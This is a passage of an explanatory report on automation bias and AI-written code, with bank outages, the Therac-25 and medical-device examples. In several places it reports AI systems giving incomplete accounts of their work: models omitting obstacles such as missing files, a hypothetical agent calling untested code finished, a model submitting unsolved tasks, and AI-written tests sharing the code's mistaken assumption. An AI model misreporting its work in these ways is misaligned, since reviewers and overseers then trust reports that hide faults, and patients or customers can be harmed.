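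People looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60 percent for more complex code, but the distance their eyes jumped between points stayed about the same. Shorter jumps suggest more detailed reading, so the researchers concluded that people were no more thorough with labelled code. They did not score how many of the planted faults people found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. People may also read more carefully in front of an eye tracker than at the end of a working day.

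### Evidence that developers are selective

Developers turn down a good deal of AI-written code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) reports that projects had merged 65 percent of the agents' pull requests that were meant to fix a problem. The figure was 82 percent for OpenAI's Codex agent but only about 42 percent for GitHub Copilot. For *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) spoke to 20 people who use AI coding tools, and 16 of them had at some point given up on an AI solution because they could not make it work.

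The rejection of an AI agent's pull request does not always mean that a reviewer found a fault. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a study in which only 35.7 percent of rejected agent pull requests reflected clear failures by the agent. Another study it cites found that some pull requests were rejected because a different one had already solved the same problem.

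*Using AI Assistants in Software Development* cites an industry survey in which 56 percent of software professionals said insecure suggestions from AI tools were common. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners, who did not reject AI-written changes outright. Their willingness to review a change depended on whether it had a limited scope, an explanation that fitted the project, tests beyond the automatic ones, and a person who would answer for it afterwards. The same paper cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code took people 11.8 percent more rounds of review than human-written code.

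Some reliance on the tools is also justified. METR reported in November 2026 that current models usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. A reviewer who accepts more code from such a model than from its predecessors may be right to do so. But METR's results concern its own test tasks, so a reviewer cannot tell from them whether a particular change is right for a particular product.

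### Fixes after merging

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for pull requests that fixed a fault introduced by an earlier merged one. An AI model sorted the candidates, and people checked samples of its results. Within 30 days, 74 of 2,012 agent changes (3.7 percent) needed such a fix, compared with 95 of 4,063 human changes (2.3 percent). Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes as for human ones (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

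In a larger set of agent changes, the same agent wrote about 70 percent of the fixes. Half of the first fixes came within a week of merging, which suggests the projects found many of these faults quickly. A device maker usually cannot correct software so easily once it is running in hospitals.

The comparison allows for differences between projects, but not for differences in the kinds of task people give to agents. It also covers only faults that someone found and fixed within a month, so it understates the gap if people check agents' code less closely after merging as well as before, and overstates it if they watch that code more closely because they distrust it.

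### Faults that look correct

Tufano and colleagues collected faults that developers attributed to AI. They searched GitHub for corrections in which developers blamed an AI tool for the fault, and confirmed 230. They also found 453 exchanges in which a developer or ChatGPT had pointed out a mistake in ChatGPT's code. They used these and their interviews with 20 people to classify the issues into 87 types.

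About a quarter of the cases were errors that stop a program from building or running, such as a call to a function that does not exist. Ordinary programming tools report most of these, so developers can find them without reading the code closely. Other errors leave code that runs and reads well. The table gives examples from the study.

| Type of fault | What happened | Why a reader might accept it |
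|---|---|---|
| Invented value | Copilot updated a security library to a new version but made up the checksum, a string used to confirm that a download is intact | A made-up checksum looks just like a real one |
| Wrong function | The code called "selectRelevantChunks" where it needed "selectChunks" | Both functions exist, and both names suit the task |
| Unwanted step | Copilot's code sorted the options in a poll alphabetically | Sorting looks tidy and deliberate |
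| Missing case | The code assumed that incoming data always contained a list of items | It handles normal data correctly |
| Lost feature | While extending a program, ChatGPT dropped functions that the developer had asked for earlier | The new code does what the latest request asked for |

The developer who corrected the wrong function blamed the bug on Copilot "and my poor review skills". Noticing the bug requires knowing what both functions do, because the line itself doesn't look suspicious. A bank could have the same problem if an agent's code used a customer's account balance instead of the balance available to spend. Both are real amounts in the right currency, and for many customers they are the same.

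Developers seem to notice early when ChatGPT's whole approach is wrong, while some kinds of small error more often get into the project. A fault in a ChatGPT conversation came to light while the developer was still working with the tool, whereas a fault in a GitHub correction had already entered the project. Tufano and colleagues found a fundamentally wrong approach 54 times in conversations and seven times in corrections. Missing cases also turned up more often in conversations, 25 times against 13. But wrong conditions, such as a faulty "if" test, appeared four times in conversations and 11 times in corrections, and invented values appeared five times in conversations and nine times in corrections.

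These numbers are small, and a small error may be easier to describe in a one-line correction. The collection also cannot show how common any fault is, since it contains only mistakes that someone noticed, attributed to AI and wrote down. Still, the interviews support the same conclusion. Nineteen of the 20 interviewees mentioned code that looks valid but contains bugs that are hard to spot by reading. Three who worked in specialised fields such as hospitals said that AI often struggled to produce correct output there.

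If AI also writes the tests, they may not expose these faults. In one conversation, ChatGPT wrote a function and later based its tests on guesses about how that function worked. Several interviewees said AI-written tests were superficial or missed what they should have checked.

### Relying on the agent's summary

A coding agent usually describes its own changes, and a busy reviewer may read that description closely and only skim the code. A ten-line summary takes much less effort to read than a 600-line change, and the reviewer learns from it what to expect in the code. The evidence for this habit is indirect because pull-request records cannot show which of the two a reviewer read.

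*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that reviewers responded faster to agents' pull requests with better-structured descriptions. This may be because clear descriptions make proper review easier, or because they make review seem less necessary. Khojah and colleagues found that 14 of their 32 participants used the displayed prompt, the instruction supposedly given to the AI tool, to guide their review. They also cite an earlier study in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had written the change. If the agent also wrote the tests, those reviewers were relying on its own tests to judge its code.

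Reviewers seem to notice some descriptions that do not match the code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) identified 406 agent pull requests with a serious mismatch. Projects still accepted 115 of them (28 percent), compared with 80 percent of the 22,841 others, and took about three and a half times as long to merge the ones they accepted. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the size and type of the change.

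A summary can also mislead by leaving things out. Suppose an agent cannot find the file of test cases for a dose calculator, so it writes the code without running those tests and reports that the calculator is finished. A reviewer who approves the change based on that report has made an omission error.

OpenAI found this kind of omission in two models it released in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that they performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex reduced these omissions substantially, so how a company sets up an agent affects how far people can trust the agent's reports.

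An agent submitting its work is weak evidence that the work is right. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes 1,750 test runs with four models. One model submitted a solution every time, but an outside check found that it had solved 44 percent of the tasks.

### More changes with fewer faults in each

Better models reduce the share of changes that contain a fault, but the number of faults that reach a released product also depends on how many changes there are and how many faults the checks miss:

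escaped defects = number of changes × share faulty × share of faulty changes missed

The figures in the next table are illustrative and do not come from any study. They assume one fault in each faulty change.

| Situation | Changes | Share faulty | Share missed | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an agent | 100 | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| With an agent, equally careful review | 300 | 5% | 20% | 3 |
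| With an agent, less careful review | 300 | 5% | 50% | 7.5 |

In this example, the agent makes half as many mistakes per change as the human developers did, but the team now accepts three times as many changes. If reviewers are as careful as before, the number of defects that get past them rises from 2 to 3. If they miss half of the faulty changes, it rises to 7.5. To keep it at 2, they could miss only about 13 percent, so they would have to review more carefully than before while handling three times as much work.

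The 50 percent figure is a guess. It cannot be improved using Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' fix rates, because those depend on how often the code was faulty, how often reviewers missed the fault, and how often someone found it within 30 days. A fix rate could be high because the agent wrote a lot of faulty code, because reviewers missed a lot of faults, or because users were unusually good at noticing them.

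A team's records can mislead in the same way. In the example, reviewers without an agent catch 8 faulty changes among 100 changes, while the less careful reviewers with an agent catch 7.5 among 300. A manager who counts only the faults found in review would see the rate fall from 8 percent to 2.5 percent and might conclude that the code had become more than three times as reliable, even though almost four times as many faulty changes had got past review.

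## How do errors get into banking software?

Errors often get into banking software through changes. Someone rewrites an old program or installs a security fix, and the change breaks something that nobody thought to test. AI increases the number of changes, both by writing code and by finding security flaws that banks have to fix. In November 2026, bank executives and a senator's office linked a series of US outages to hurried fixes of this kind. Their accounts do not show that AI wrote any faulty code.

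### How banks use AI in development

It is easier to find out that a bank uses AI than how much of its code AI writes. Kell (2026), in *How bottom-line focused financial firms are finding ROI in AI*, described financial firms as some of the most aggressive adopters of AI in corporate America. PYMNTS reported in *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026) that about half of banks were trying out AI agents in July. By then, major US banks were assigning agents actual work in trading, treasury and wealth management, according to Almazora's *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (2026). These reports don't measure how much banks use AI in software development, because a bank's agents may not work on its code.

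Banks disagree about who should have AI coding tools. Goldman Sachs has largely restricted Anthropic's Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub tools to engineers and quantitative specialists, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026), while BNY lets its staff in general build with AI. Goldman's policy keeps the tools with people who can read the code. A payments clerk who asks AI for a small program to compare two lists of transactions may know the business rule better than an engineer does, but may be unable to tell whether the program is right.

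Many banks still run core systems written decades ago, and AI can translate these old programs into modern languages. Stokel-Walker pointed out in *AI code causes real world production outages* (2026) that often only experienced engineers know how the parts of such a system fit together. A neat translation can therefore lose a rule that nobody wrote down. Suppose an old program drops fractions of a cent when it calculates monthly interest, and the new one rounds to the nearest cent. No account's monthly interest differs by more than one cent, and a reviewer who compares a few statements may see no difference. Across ten million accounts, an average difference of half a cent costs the bank about $50,000 a month.

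### A payment sent twice

The next example is hypothetical, but programmers were making the mistake it describes long before AI. A bank wants its app to cope with brief network problems, so a developer asks an AI assistant for code that sends a payment and tries again if the first attempt fails. The assistant writes a function that sends a request to the bank's payment service, waits ten seconds for a reply, and resends the request if it receives an error or no reply.

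A customer then uses the app to pay $900 in rent:

1. The app sends the request.
2. The payment service posts the payment, taking $900 from the customer's account.
3. The service is busy, and its confirmation takes twelve seconds to arrive.
4. After ten seconds, the app stops waiting and treats the payment as failed.
5. The app sends the request again.
6. The service cannot recognise the request as a repeat, so it takes another $900.
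7. The app receives a confirmation and shows the customer one successful payment.

The mistake is in step 4. A timeout means only that no reply arrived in time, so the payment may or may not have gone through.

| What happened at the payment service | What the app receives | Result of sending again | Did the assistant test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rejected the request | An error | Customer pays once | Yes |
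| It never received the request | Nothing | Customer pays once | Yes |
| It posted the payment, but the reply was late or lost | Nothing in time | Customer pays twice | No |

The assistant also writes the tests. It creates a stand-in for the payment service that fails on the first attempt and works on the second, then checks that the function ends with a successful payment. No money moves in any of the simulated failures. The tests pass because they are based on the same assumption as the code, that no reply means no payment. This is a shared-cause failure, in which several checks miss the same fault for the same reason.

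The reviewer sees tidy code and passing tests. The code meets the written requirement that payments get through despite brief network faults, so the change passes verification. It would fail validation, because customers need each payment to go through exactly once. To notice this, the reviewer has to think of a case that appears in neither the code nor the tests. Approving the change because nothing flagged that case is an omission error.

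A trial run might not reveal the fault either. Suppose one confirmation in 10,000 arrives after the ten-second limit. In a trial of 5,000 payments, the chance of seeing no duplicates is 0.9999 to the power of 5,000, or about 61 percent. Once the app handles two million payments a day, it will take about 200 of them twice. The number would be far higher when the payment service was slow, and the repeated requests would slow it further.

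Apps usually prevent duplicate payments by giving each payment a unique reference and reusing it on every attempt, so that the service can recognise a repeat. A test that posts the payment and then withholds the reply would reveal a missing reference. A current AI model may well add the reference unprompted, which protects customers but also gives the reviewer one more reason to assume that the next change is safe.

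### The outages of November 2026

On Thursday 12 November, a Microsoft outage disrupted Outlook and Teams. The next day, a failure in the air traffic control system grounded all US flights for several hours. On Monday 16 November, thousands of bank customers reported trouble reaching their accounts (Bussewitz and Sweet, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*, 2026).

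Mack, Casiano and Curto (2026) reported in *JPMorgan Chase systems recovering following hourslong nationwide technical outage* that JPMorgan Chase customers had difficulty withdrawing money and completing transactions until the bank resolved the problem hours later. A spokesman blamed "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system", meaning equipment on the bank's own sites. He said the problem was confined to Chase and had slowed other banks' transactions only when they involved Chase.

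Reports conflict on whether other banks' systems failed as well. WSOC-TV's *Customers fear systemic vulnerability amid wave of tech failures* (2026) listed Wells Fargo, Bank of America and US Bank alongside Chase, and counted three nationwide banking interruptions in seven days. Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026) reported outages at Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan that week. But Bussewitz and Sweet reported that Bank of America and Citigroup had no trouble with their own services on the Monday. A US Bank spokesman said the bank's systems were not directly affected, though customers might see delays with Zelle, a network for sending money between banks.

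Some of this conflict may come from how a failure looks to customers. If a Wells Fargo customer sends money to a friend at Chase and the payment gets stuck, the customer may well report a fault at Wells Fargo.

#### The case against rushed fixes

Two days after the Chase outage, a more specific explanation emerged. AI models had been finding security flaws in banks' and agencies' systems, and the organisations were rushing to install fixes, known as patches. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the "banking outages" and to the failure of an internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA).

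The Washington Sun reported a similar account from three unnamed people familiar with private conversations. They said Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that fixes for flaws found by AI caused the outages. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to these sources, the fixes had temporarily overwhelmed the systems. A congressional official told the Sun that organisations were pushing through more patches at once "than the system was designed for" (quoted in Slashdot, *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages*, 2026).

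Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, reported on 24 November that the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, had since publicly blamed recent banking glitches on real-time patching against AI-related security threats. His statement is better evidence than an unnamed source's, because he runs one of the banks named in the reports. But he cannot speak for JPMorgan's systems, and bank executives have an interest in presenting outages as a side effect of better security.

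Official statements were more cautious. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee that nothing so far indicated the outages were related, according to *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The NSA attributed its own trouble to scheduled routine maintenance. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, blamed new technology running on very old computers. He was 98 percent certain there had been no cyberattack, Tangermann reported in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026).

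Hackers accessed some of Chase's customer marketing data in a cyberattack, but the bank said the breach was unrelated to the outage (Boggs, 2026, *Chase Bank customers may be affected after hackers access marketing data*).

These accounts can all be true. A patch can introduce a software bug, and installing patches is routine maintenance. Outages at separate organisations can also cluster without one causing another, if the organisations are all patching faster than usual.

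There is little doubt that a software failure at Chase disrupted payments, including some at other banks, at a time when organisations were fixing unusually large numbers of security flaws. That a fix caused the Chase failure is an inference from what Warner's office and unnamed sources said about the banking outages in general. Blaming AI-written code would require a further inference, which none of these officials or executives made. AI found the flaws, but people at the bank or one of its suppliers may have written the fixes.

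The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) may be able to settle the question. Its head, Jonathan Gould, called the JPMorgan outage an "isolated incident", but *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs* (Kitson, 2026) reported that the agency planned a thorough investigation to check banks' accounts and look for weaknesses in their systems.

#### The growth in fixes

In October 2026, Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Stanciuc cites. The security firm Qualys counted more than 1,200 in November, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. A single update can fix many flaws, so a bank's workload will not have grown by the same factor. But Microsoft is only one supplier, and banks are also using AI to search their own systems for flaws.

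Bank of America assigned 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos and other AI models had found, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of America Deploys 4,000 Workers to Patch Vulnerabilities* (2026). The effort cost hundreds of millions of dollars, Colliander reported in *Bank of America tog in 1 000 konsulter* (2026). The bank hired the contractors in the second quarter, according to Tech Times UK's *Bank of America Hires 1,000 Extra Staff in Frantic Race* (2026), so it was struggling with the number of flaws months before the outages. Its leaders credited AI with revenue growth and productivity gains for that quarter, Crosman reported in *Bank of America's Moynihan touts 'good economics' of AI* (2026). A bank that counts the hours AI saves but not the work it creates will overestimate the benefit, though finding a flaw before an attacker does is valuable.

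Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026, of which 1,363, or about 1.4 percent, were known to have been exploited. Many fixes could probably have waited for full testing, but staff had to decide which ones without knowing which flaws attackers would exploit next.

As with agents' code changes, more fixes mean more failures even if staff are as careful with each one as before. If one hurried fix in 500 causes an outage, a bank that increases its fixes from 20 a month to 160 can expect an outage about every three months instead of every two years.

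#### Uncritical approval or too little time?

Commentators disagree on whether staff trusted the tools too much. Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that AI may not identify what else fixing a flaw will break, and that the person approving the patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". If he is right, approvers were relying on advice that left out what they most needed to know, like a reviewer who reads only an agent's summary of its code.

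Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance blamed the outages on the volume of updates. He said that staff don't always have time to test every update fully, and that attackers can exploit a known flaw until the fix is installed. He compared the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. He hopes the number of fixes will peak and then fall as organisations repair the underlying problems. Another commentator blamed release processes that were not designed for so many changes, rather than exhausted engineers approving fixes without scrutiny.

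Yuval Itzchakov, of the security company A Security, told Reuters that emergency patches often reach core systems within hours, without full testing. Skipping tests is not necessarily automation bias, because a manager may know that a fix is untested and decide, perhaps correctly, that an attack is the greater danger.

Most of these commentators work for companies that sell AI or security products, and none works for the banks concerned. The banks' own records would be better evidence. A manager's signed statement accepting the risk of an untested fix would support Steinhauer's account. If staff had time to run the tests but approved the fix seconds after an AI tool recommended it, automation bias would be a more likely explanation.

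Both problems can occur together, because a long queue gives people a reason to skip tests and to accept an AI tool's ranking of what is urgent. Forlini says the tools may have overstated how serious some flaws were. Rushing out a fix because of a wrong severity rating would be a commission error, even if the fix contained no mistakes.

### Surveys that blame AI code

Undo, which sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies that develop mission-critical software in July and August 2026. According to Stokel-Walker, 81 percent said their organisation had experienced an incident or outage linked to its use of AI coding tools in the previous six months.

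Undo benefits if companies worry about bugs, but the larger problem is that a company counts towards the 81 percent whether it had one incident or a hundred. Suppose each AI-assisted change has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an incident, and a company makes 2,000 such changes in six months. The chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent. Even a fault rate this low could therefore produce a figure as high as Undo's.

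There is also no figure comparable to the 81 percent for code that people wrote without AI, and large companies had outages before they used these tools. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents' changes to open-source code needed fixing more often than human ones. This is better evidence of a difference, although their comparison does not cover banks.

Other survey answers bear more directly on uncritical trust. The leaders reported that 35 percent of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it. This is a rough estimate, since few managers could measure it, but it suggests that many know their teams are releasing code they don't fully understand. Ninety-three percent said that an AI hallucination, a plausible but false output, had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem's cause. During an outage, such a mistake could send engineers to repair the wrong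 system while customers wait.

The survey also gives some reason to doubt that AI has sped up delivery. Seventy-nine percent of the leaders said their release cycles were no faster than before AI. The leaders reported that their engineers spent an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. Undo has an obvious interest in the debugging figure, and without a figure from before AI, it is impossible to tell how much of that time the tools added.

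### Errors in decisions about customers

Bank employees can also make mistakes by acting on AI output in credit, fraud or compliance work, but publicly documented cases are hard to find.

The shortage of cases is weak evidence that these errors are rare, because they are much less visible than an outage. Suppose an AI tool summarises a suspicious account for a compliance analyst, leaves out two transfers to a shell company, and recommends closing the alert. The analyst agrees and closes the case under their own name, and no one has a reason to reopen it unless the police or a regulator ask about the account. A wrongly refused loan can be even harder to detect, since the applicant never gets the chance to repay it.

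A bank could look for such errors by having other staff investigate a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the AI summaries. If analysts had wrongly closed 1 percent of all alerts, a sample of 300 would contain about three of those mistakes, and the chance that it contained none would be about 5 percent.

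## How do errors get into medical device software?

Errors get into medical device software when people who have come to trust the software miss a mistake in its requirements, risk analysis or code. The best-documented example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. People wrote its code, but the manufacturer and the hospitals trusted it much as some developers now trust AI output. Device makers can now use AI to write code, tests and risk documents, but there is little good evidence of how many do.

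### Software in place of interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam about 100 times as strong as electron treatment, because a filter in the beam's path absorbed most of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive a lethal dose.

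Radiation therapy machines traditionally had interlocks, physical devices that stop a machine from running in an unsafe state, like the switch that turns off a microwave oven when the door opens. On the Therac-25, the manufacturer, AECL, replaced many of the interlocks with software checks. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a 1983 safety analysis that left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. The analysis put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

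AECL tested the software less thoroughly than its quality assurance manager first suggested. He told a meeting of users that the company had tested it for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

### A fault that depended on typing speed

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, was preparing to give a man 180 rads of electrons (a rad is a unit of radiation dose). She typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electron. Several parts of the program ran at the same time and shared data, and her correction did not reach all of them:

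1. The operator entered "x" and moved to the bottom of the form, so the software treated the prescription as complete.
2. The software loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds, the operator moved back up the form, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom.
4. The part of the program that controlled the turntable read the new entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
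5. The part that controlled the beam checked for edits only at the start of the eight seconds, so it kept the X-ray settings.
6. The screen showed the corrected prescription and the message "beam ready", and the operator turned on the beam.

Later simulations estimated the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after the accident, the same operator made the same correction while treating another man, who also received a fatal overdose.

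Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. It is very hard to find by ordinary testing. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day after the first Tyler accident but could not reproduce the error. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they found that fast editing triggered it. He had to practise before he could type quickly enough, and AECL reproduced the fault only after he explained that speed mattered.

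An earlier AECL machine, the Therac-20, had the same fault but did not injure anyone. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses blew whenever a new class of students started using their Therac-20. The students' unusual prescription edits triggered the fault, but separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. Leveson (2017) argues in *The Therac-25* that software is safe or unsafe only in a particular setting, so a good record in one product does not show that it is safe in another. This also applies when a coding agent reuses a function from an older device.

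### Why people discounted the warnings

Both times, the machine shut down after the overdose and displayed "Malfunction 54", a code that the hospital's manuals did not explain. In the first accident, the display also showed a dose of only 6 of the 202 units requested, because the overdose had overwhelmed the sensors. The stop counted as a minor pause, which the operator could clear by pressing "P". She pressed it, and the beam came on again as the patient was getting up to find help. She could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

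Operators routinely pressed "P" to proceed after a malfunction. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, and that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible. Operators had learned to dismiss alarms after seeing many harmless ones, as Parasuraman and Riley later described.

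The operator at Tyler had a reading that indicated too little radiation and no other instrument to compare it with, so it would be unfair to blame this on carelessness. Leveson and Turner argue that a company cannot expect operators to verify software without giving them a way to detect its errors.

AECL knew more than any single hospital did, but it also dismissed the evidence.

| Accident | AECL's response |
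|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | Engineers told the hospital's physicist that the fault he had asked about was not possible |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | The company suspected a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the failure, and claimed that its changes reduced the hazard at least 100,000-fold |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | A support supervisor wrote that the machine could not have caused the injury |
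| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | An engineer reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient, and the company suggested an electrical problem |

After the Hamilton accident, AECL reported a large improvement in safety. A physicist at Yakima later wrote that this was why staff there had not suspected an overdose. They considered other causes, and even X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the striped burn on her hip.

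In January 1987, a different software fault led to another fatal overdose at Yakima. The FDA concluded that software alone could not ensure the machine's safety and called for a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also sent the FDA test results meant to show that its repair of the Tyler fault worked, but an FDA reviewer noticed that they showed the opposite. AECL explained that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly, but evidently nobody at the company had caught the mistake before sending the results.

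The Therac-25 accidents were unusual because they involved coding errors. According to Leveson and Turner, most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as a condition that nobody thought of. Leveson wrote in 2017 that this was still true. AI could therefore affect safety at least as much through the requirements and risk documents it drafts as through the code it writes.

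### How device makers use AI

Device makers have good reason to want help with documents, because few people have the expertise to work out which parts of the risk file, requirements and test records need to change whenever a device changes. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers on using language models in safety engineering, only a few of which dealt directly with medical devices.

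In many of these studies, researchers gave a model a description of a system and asked it to list what could go wrong. The models quickly produced useful suggestions, but they also missed rare hazards, repeated themselves and proposed weak safeguards. Missing hazards are harder for a reviewer to notice than repeated entries, so they can easily lead to omission errors.

*Vibe Medicine* (2026) describes existing AI agents that draft quality and software documents for medical devices. In one example, a hospital team is building a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents give the team a safety classification and a checklist of the design and test records it needs. The paper recommends treating such documents as drafts and having qualified people review them rigorously.

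Much of the published evidence on how many companies use AI comes from firms that sell to them. In a 2025 survey commissioned by Propel Software, 24 percent of medical device companies reported using AI in their product processes, compared with 51 percent of high-tech companies. TransPerfect's *Why 75% of Medical Device Manufacturers Are Disappointed with Their AI Results* cites a survey of more than 100 clinical and regulatory professionals, nearly half of whom had introduced AI or were evaluating it. That share is higher than the 24 percent in Propel's survey partly because it includes people who were still deciding.

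Neither of the two surveys described here measured how much medical device code AI writes. McKinsey's *Scaling gen AI in the medtech industry* says medical technology companies most often adopt generative AI in research and development, but people there often use it to find or summarise research papers. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) cites a survey of developers in general, in which 51 percent of professionals used AI tools daily. Some device developers probably do the same, but the figure is a poor guide to how many, because their employers may restrict the tools.

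A trial in the car industry gives some idea of how engineers behave when mistakes can injure people. In *Generation and Verification* (2026), developers at the car-parts maker AUMOVIO tried an AI assistant that could both write and check code. They used it most for checking, often on code they already had, and did not fully trust its output despite its good test scores. This is encouraging, though people may be more careful in a pilot than after a year of daily use. The developers also preferred the faster version of the assistant, so they may use a slow check less over time.

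### An infusion pump that confuses pounds and kilograms

The following example is hypothetical. Doctors prescribe some drugs by body weight, and an infusion pump has to convert the prescription into a flow rate:

rate (mL/h) = dose (mcg/kg/min) × weight (kg) × 60 ÷ concentration (mcg/mL)

Suppose a doctor prescribes 5 micrograms per kilogram per minute (mcg/kg/min) for a patient who weighs 70 kg, and each millilitre of fluid contains 1,600 mcg of the drug. The correct rate is 5 × 70 × 60 ÷ 1,600, or 13.1 mL/h, where the 60 converts minutes to hours.

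The manufacturer wants nurses to be able to enter weights in pounds, so a developer asks a coding agent to add this option. The agent writes code that correctly converts the weight to kilograms and saves it in the patient's record. But the code calculates the dose using the number the nurse typed instead of the converted weight. When a nurse enters the same patient's weight as 154 pounds, the pump calculates a rate of 5 × 154 × 60 ÷ 1,600, or 28.9 mL/h, and the patient receives 2.2 times the prescribed dose.

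A reviewer who sees the correct conversion may assume that the calculation uses it. Several automatic checks could miss the fault too:

| Check | Result | Why it misses the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Is the weight below 300 kg? | Pass | 154 is a possible weight in kilograms |
| Is the rate below 50 mL/h? | Pass | 28.9 mL/h would be correct for a patient who weighs 154 kg |
| Is the dose within the drug's limits? | Pass | The software works back from the rate using the same wrong weight, and gets 5 mcg/kg/min |
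| Does the formula give 13.1 for a weight of 70? | Pass | The test enters the weight in kilograms |
| Does 154 pounds convert to 70 kg? | Pass | The test covers the conversion but not the calculation that should use it |

The dose check looks like an independent safeguard, but it is a shared-cause failure because it relies on the same wrong number as the calculation. The rate check is independent of the weight, but it is too loose to help most patients:

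| Patient's weight | Correct rate | Rate if the pump uses pounds | Does a limit of 50 mL/h stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg (44 lb) | 3.8 mL/h | 8.3 mL/h | No |
| 70 kg (154 lb) | 13.1 mL/h | 28.9 mL/h | No |
| 130 kg (287 lb) | 24.4 mL/h | 53.8 mL/h | Yes |

Lowering the limit to 20 mL/h would protect the 70 kg patient, but the pump would then reject the correct rate for the 130 kg patient. The pump would still allow the wrong rate for the child, which is lower than the correct rate for either adult. A hardware interlock can stop a beam that is 100 times too strong, but it would have the same difficulty here because the pump is running at an ordinary speed.

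This fault is much easier to find than the one in the Therac-25, because it occurs every time someone enters a weight in pounds. A tester who enters 154 pounds and expects 13.1 mL/h will find it on the first attempt. Whether anyone writes that test may depend on the risk file. Gangopadhyay and colleagues list hazards that a pump's safety analysis must consider, including wrong dose entry, wrong flow rate and use under time pressure. If an AI-drafted risk file covers all of these but leaves out confusion between units, the testers may never think to try pounds.

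### A drug maker that relied on AI agents

The FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, describes a company that relied on AI to find out what the rules required. Purolea made homeopathic drugs in Michigan, and the case did not involve a medical device or software, but it is relevant because device makers can use AI to write the same kinds of document that Purolea did.

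FDA investigators inspected the factory in October 2025. The owner told them she had used AI agents to help the firm comply with FDA regulations. The agents had produced drug specifications, procedures and the master records that set out how to make and control each product.

The investigators found that Purolea had sold its drugs without process validation, which is evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. The owner replied that she had not known the law required it, because the AI agent had never told her. This is a clear example of an omission error. Because the error was unrelated to the quality of the documents the agent wrote, even a careful proofreader might have missed it.

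The FDA told Purolea that it must review AI-generated documents to ensure they are accurate and comply with manufacturing rules, and that failing to do so was a violation. The firm had already stopped making drugs. If it resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces or recommends.

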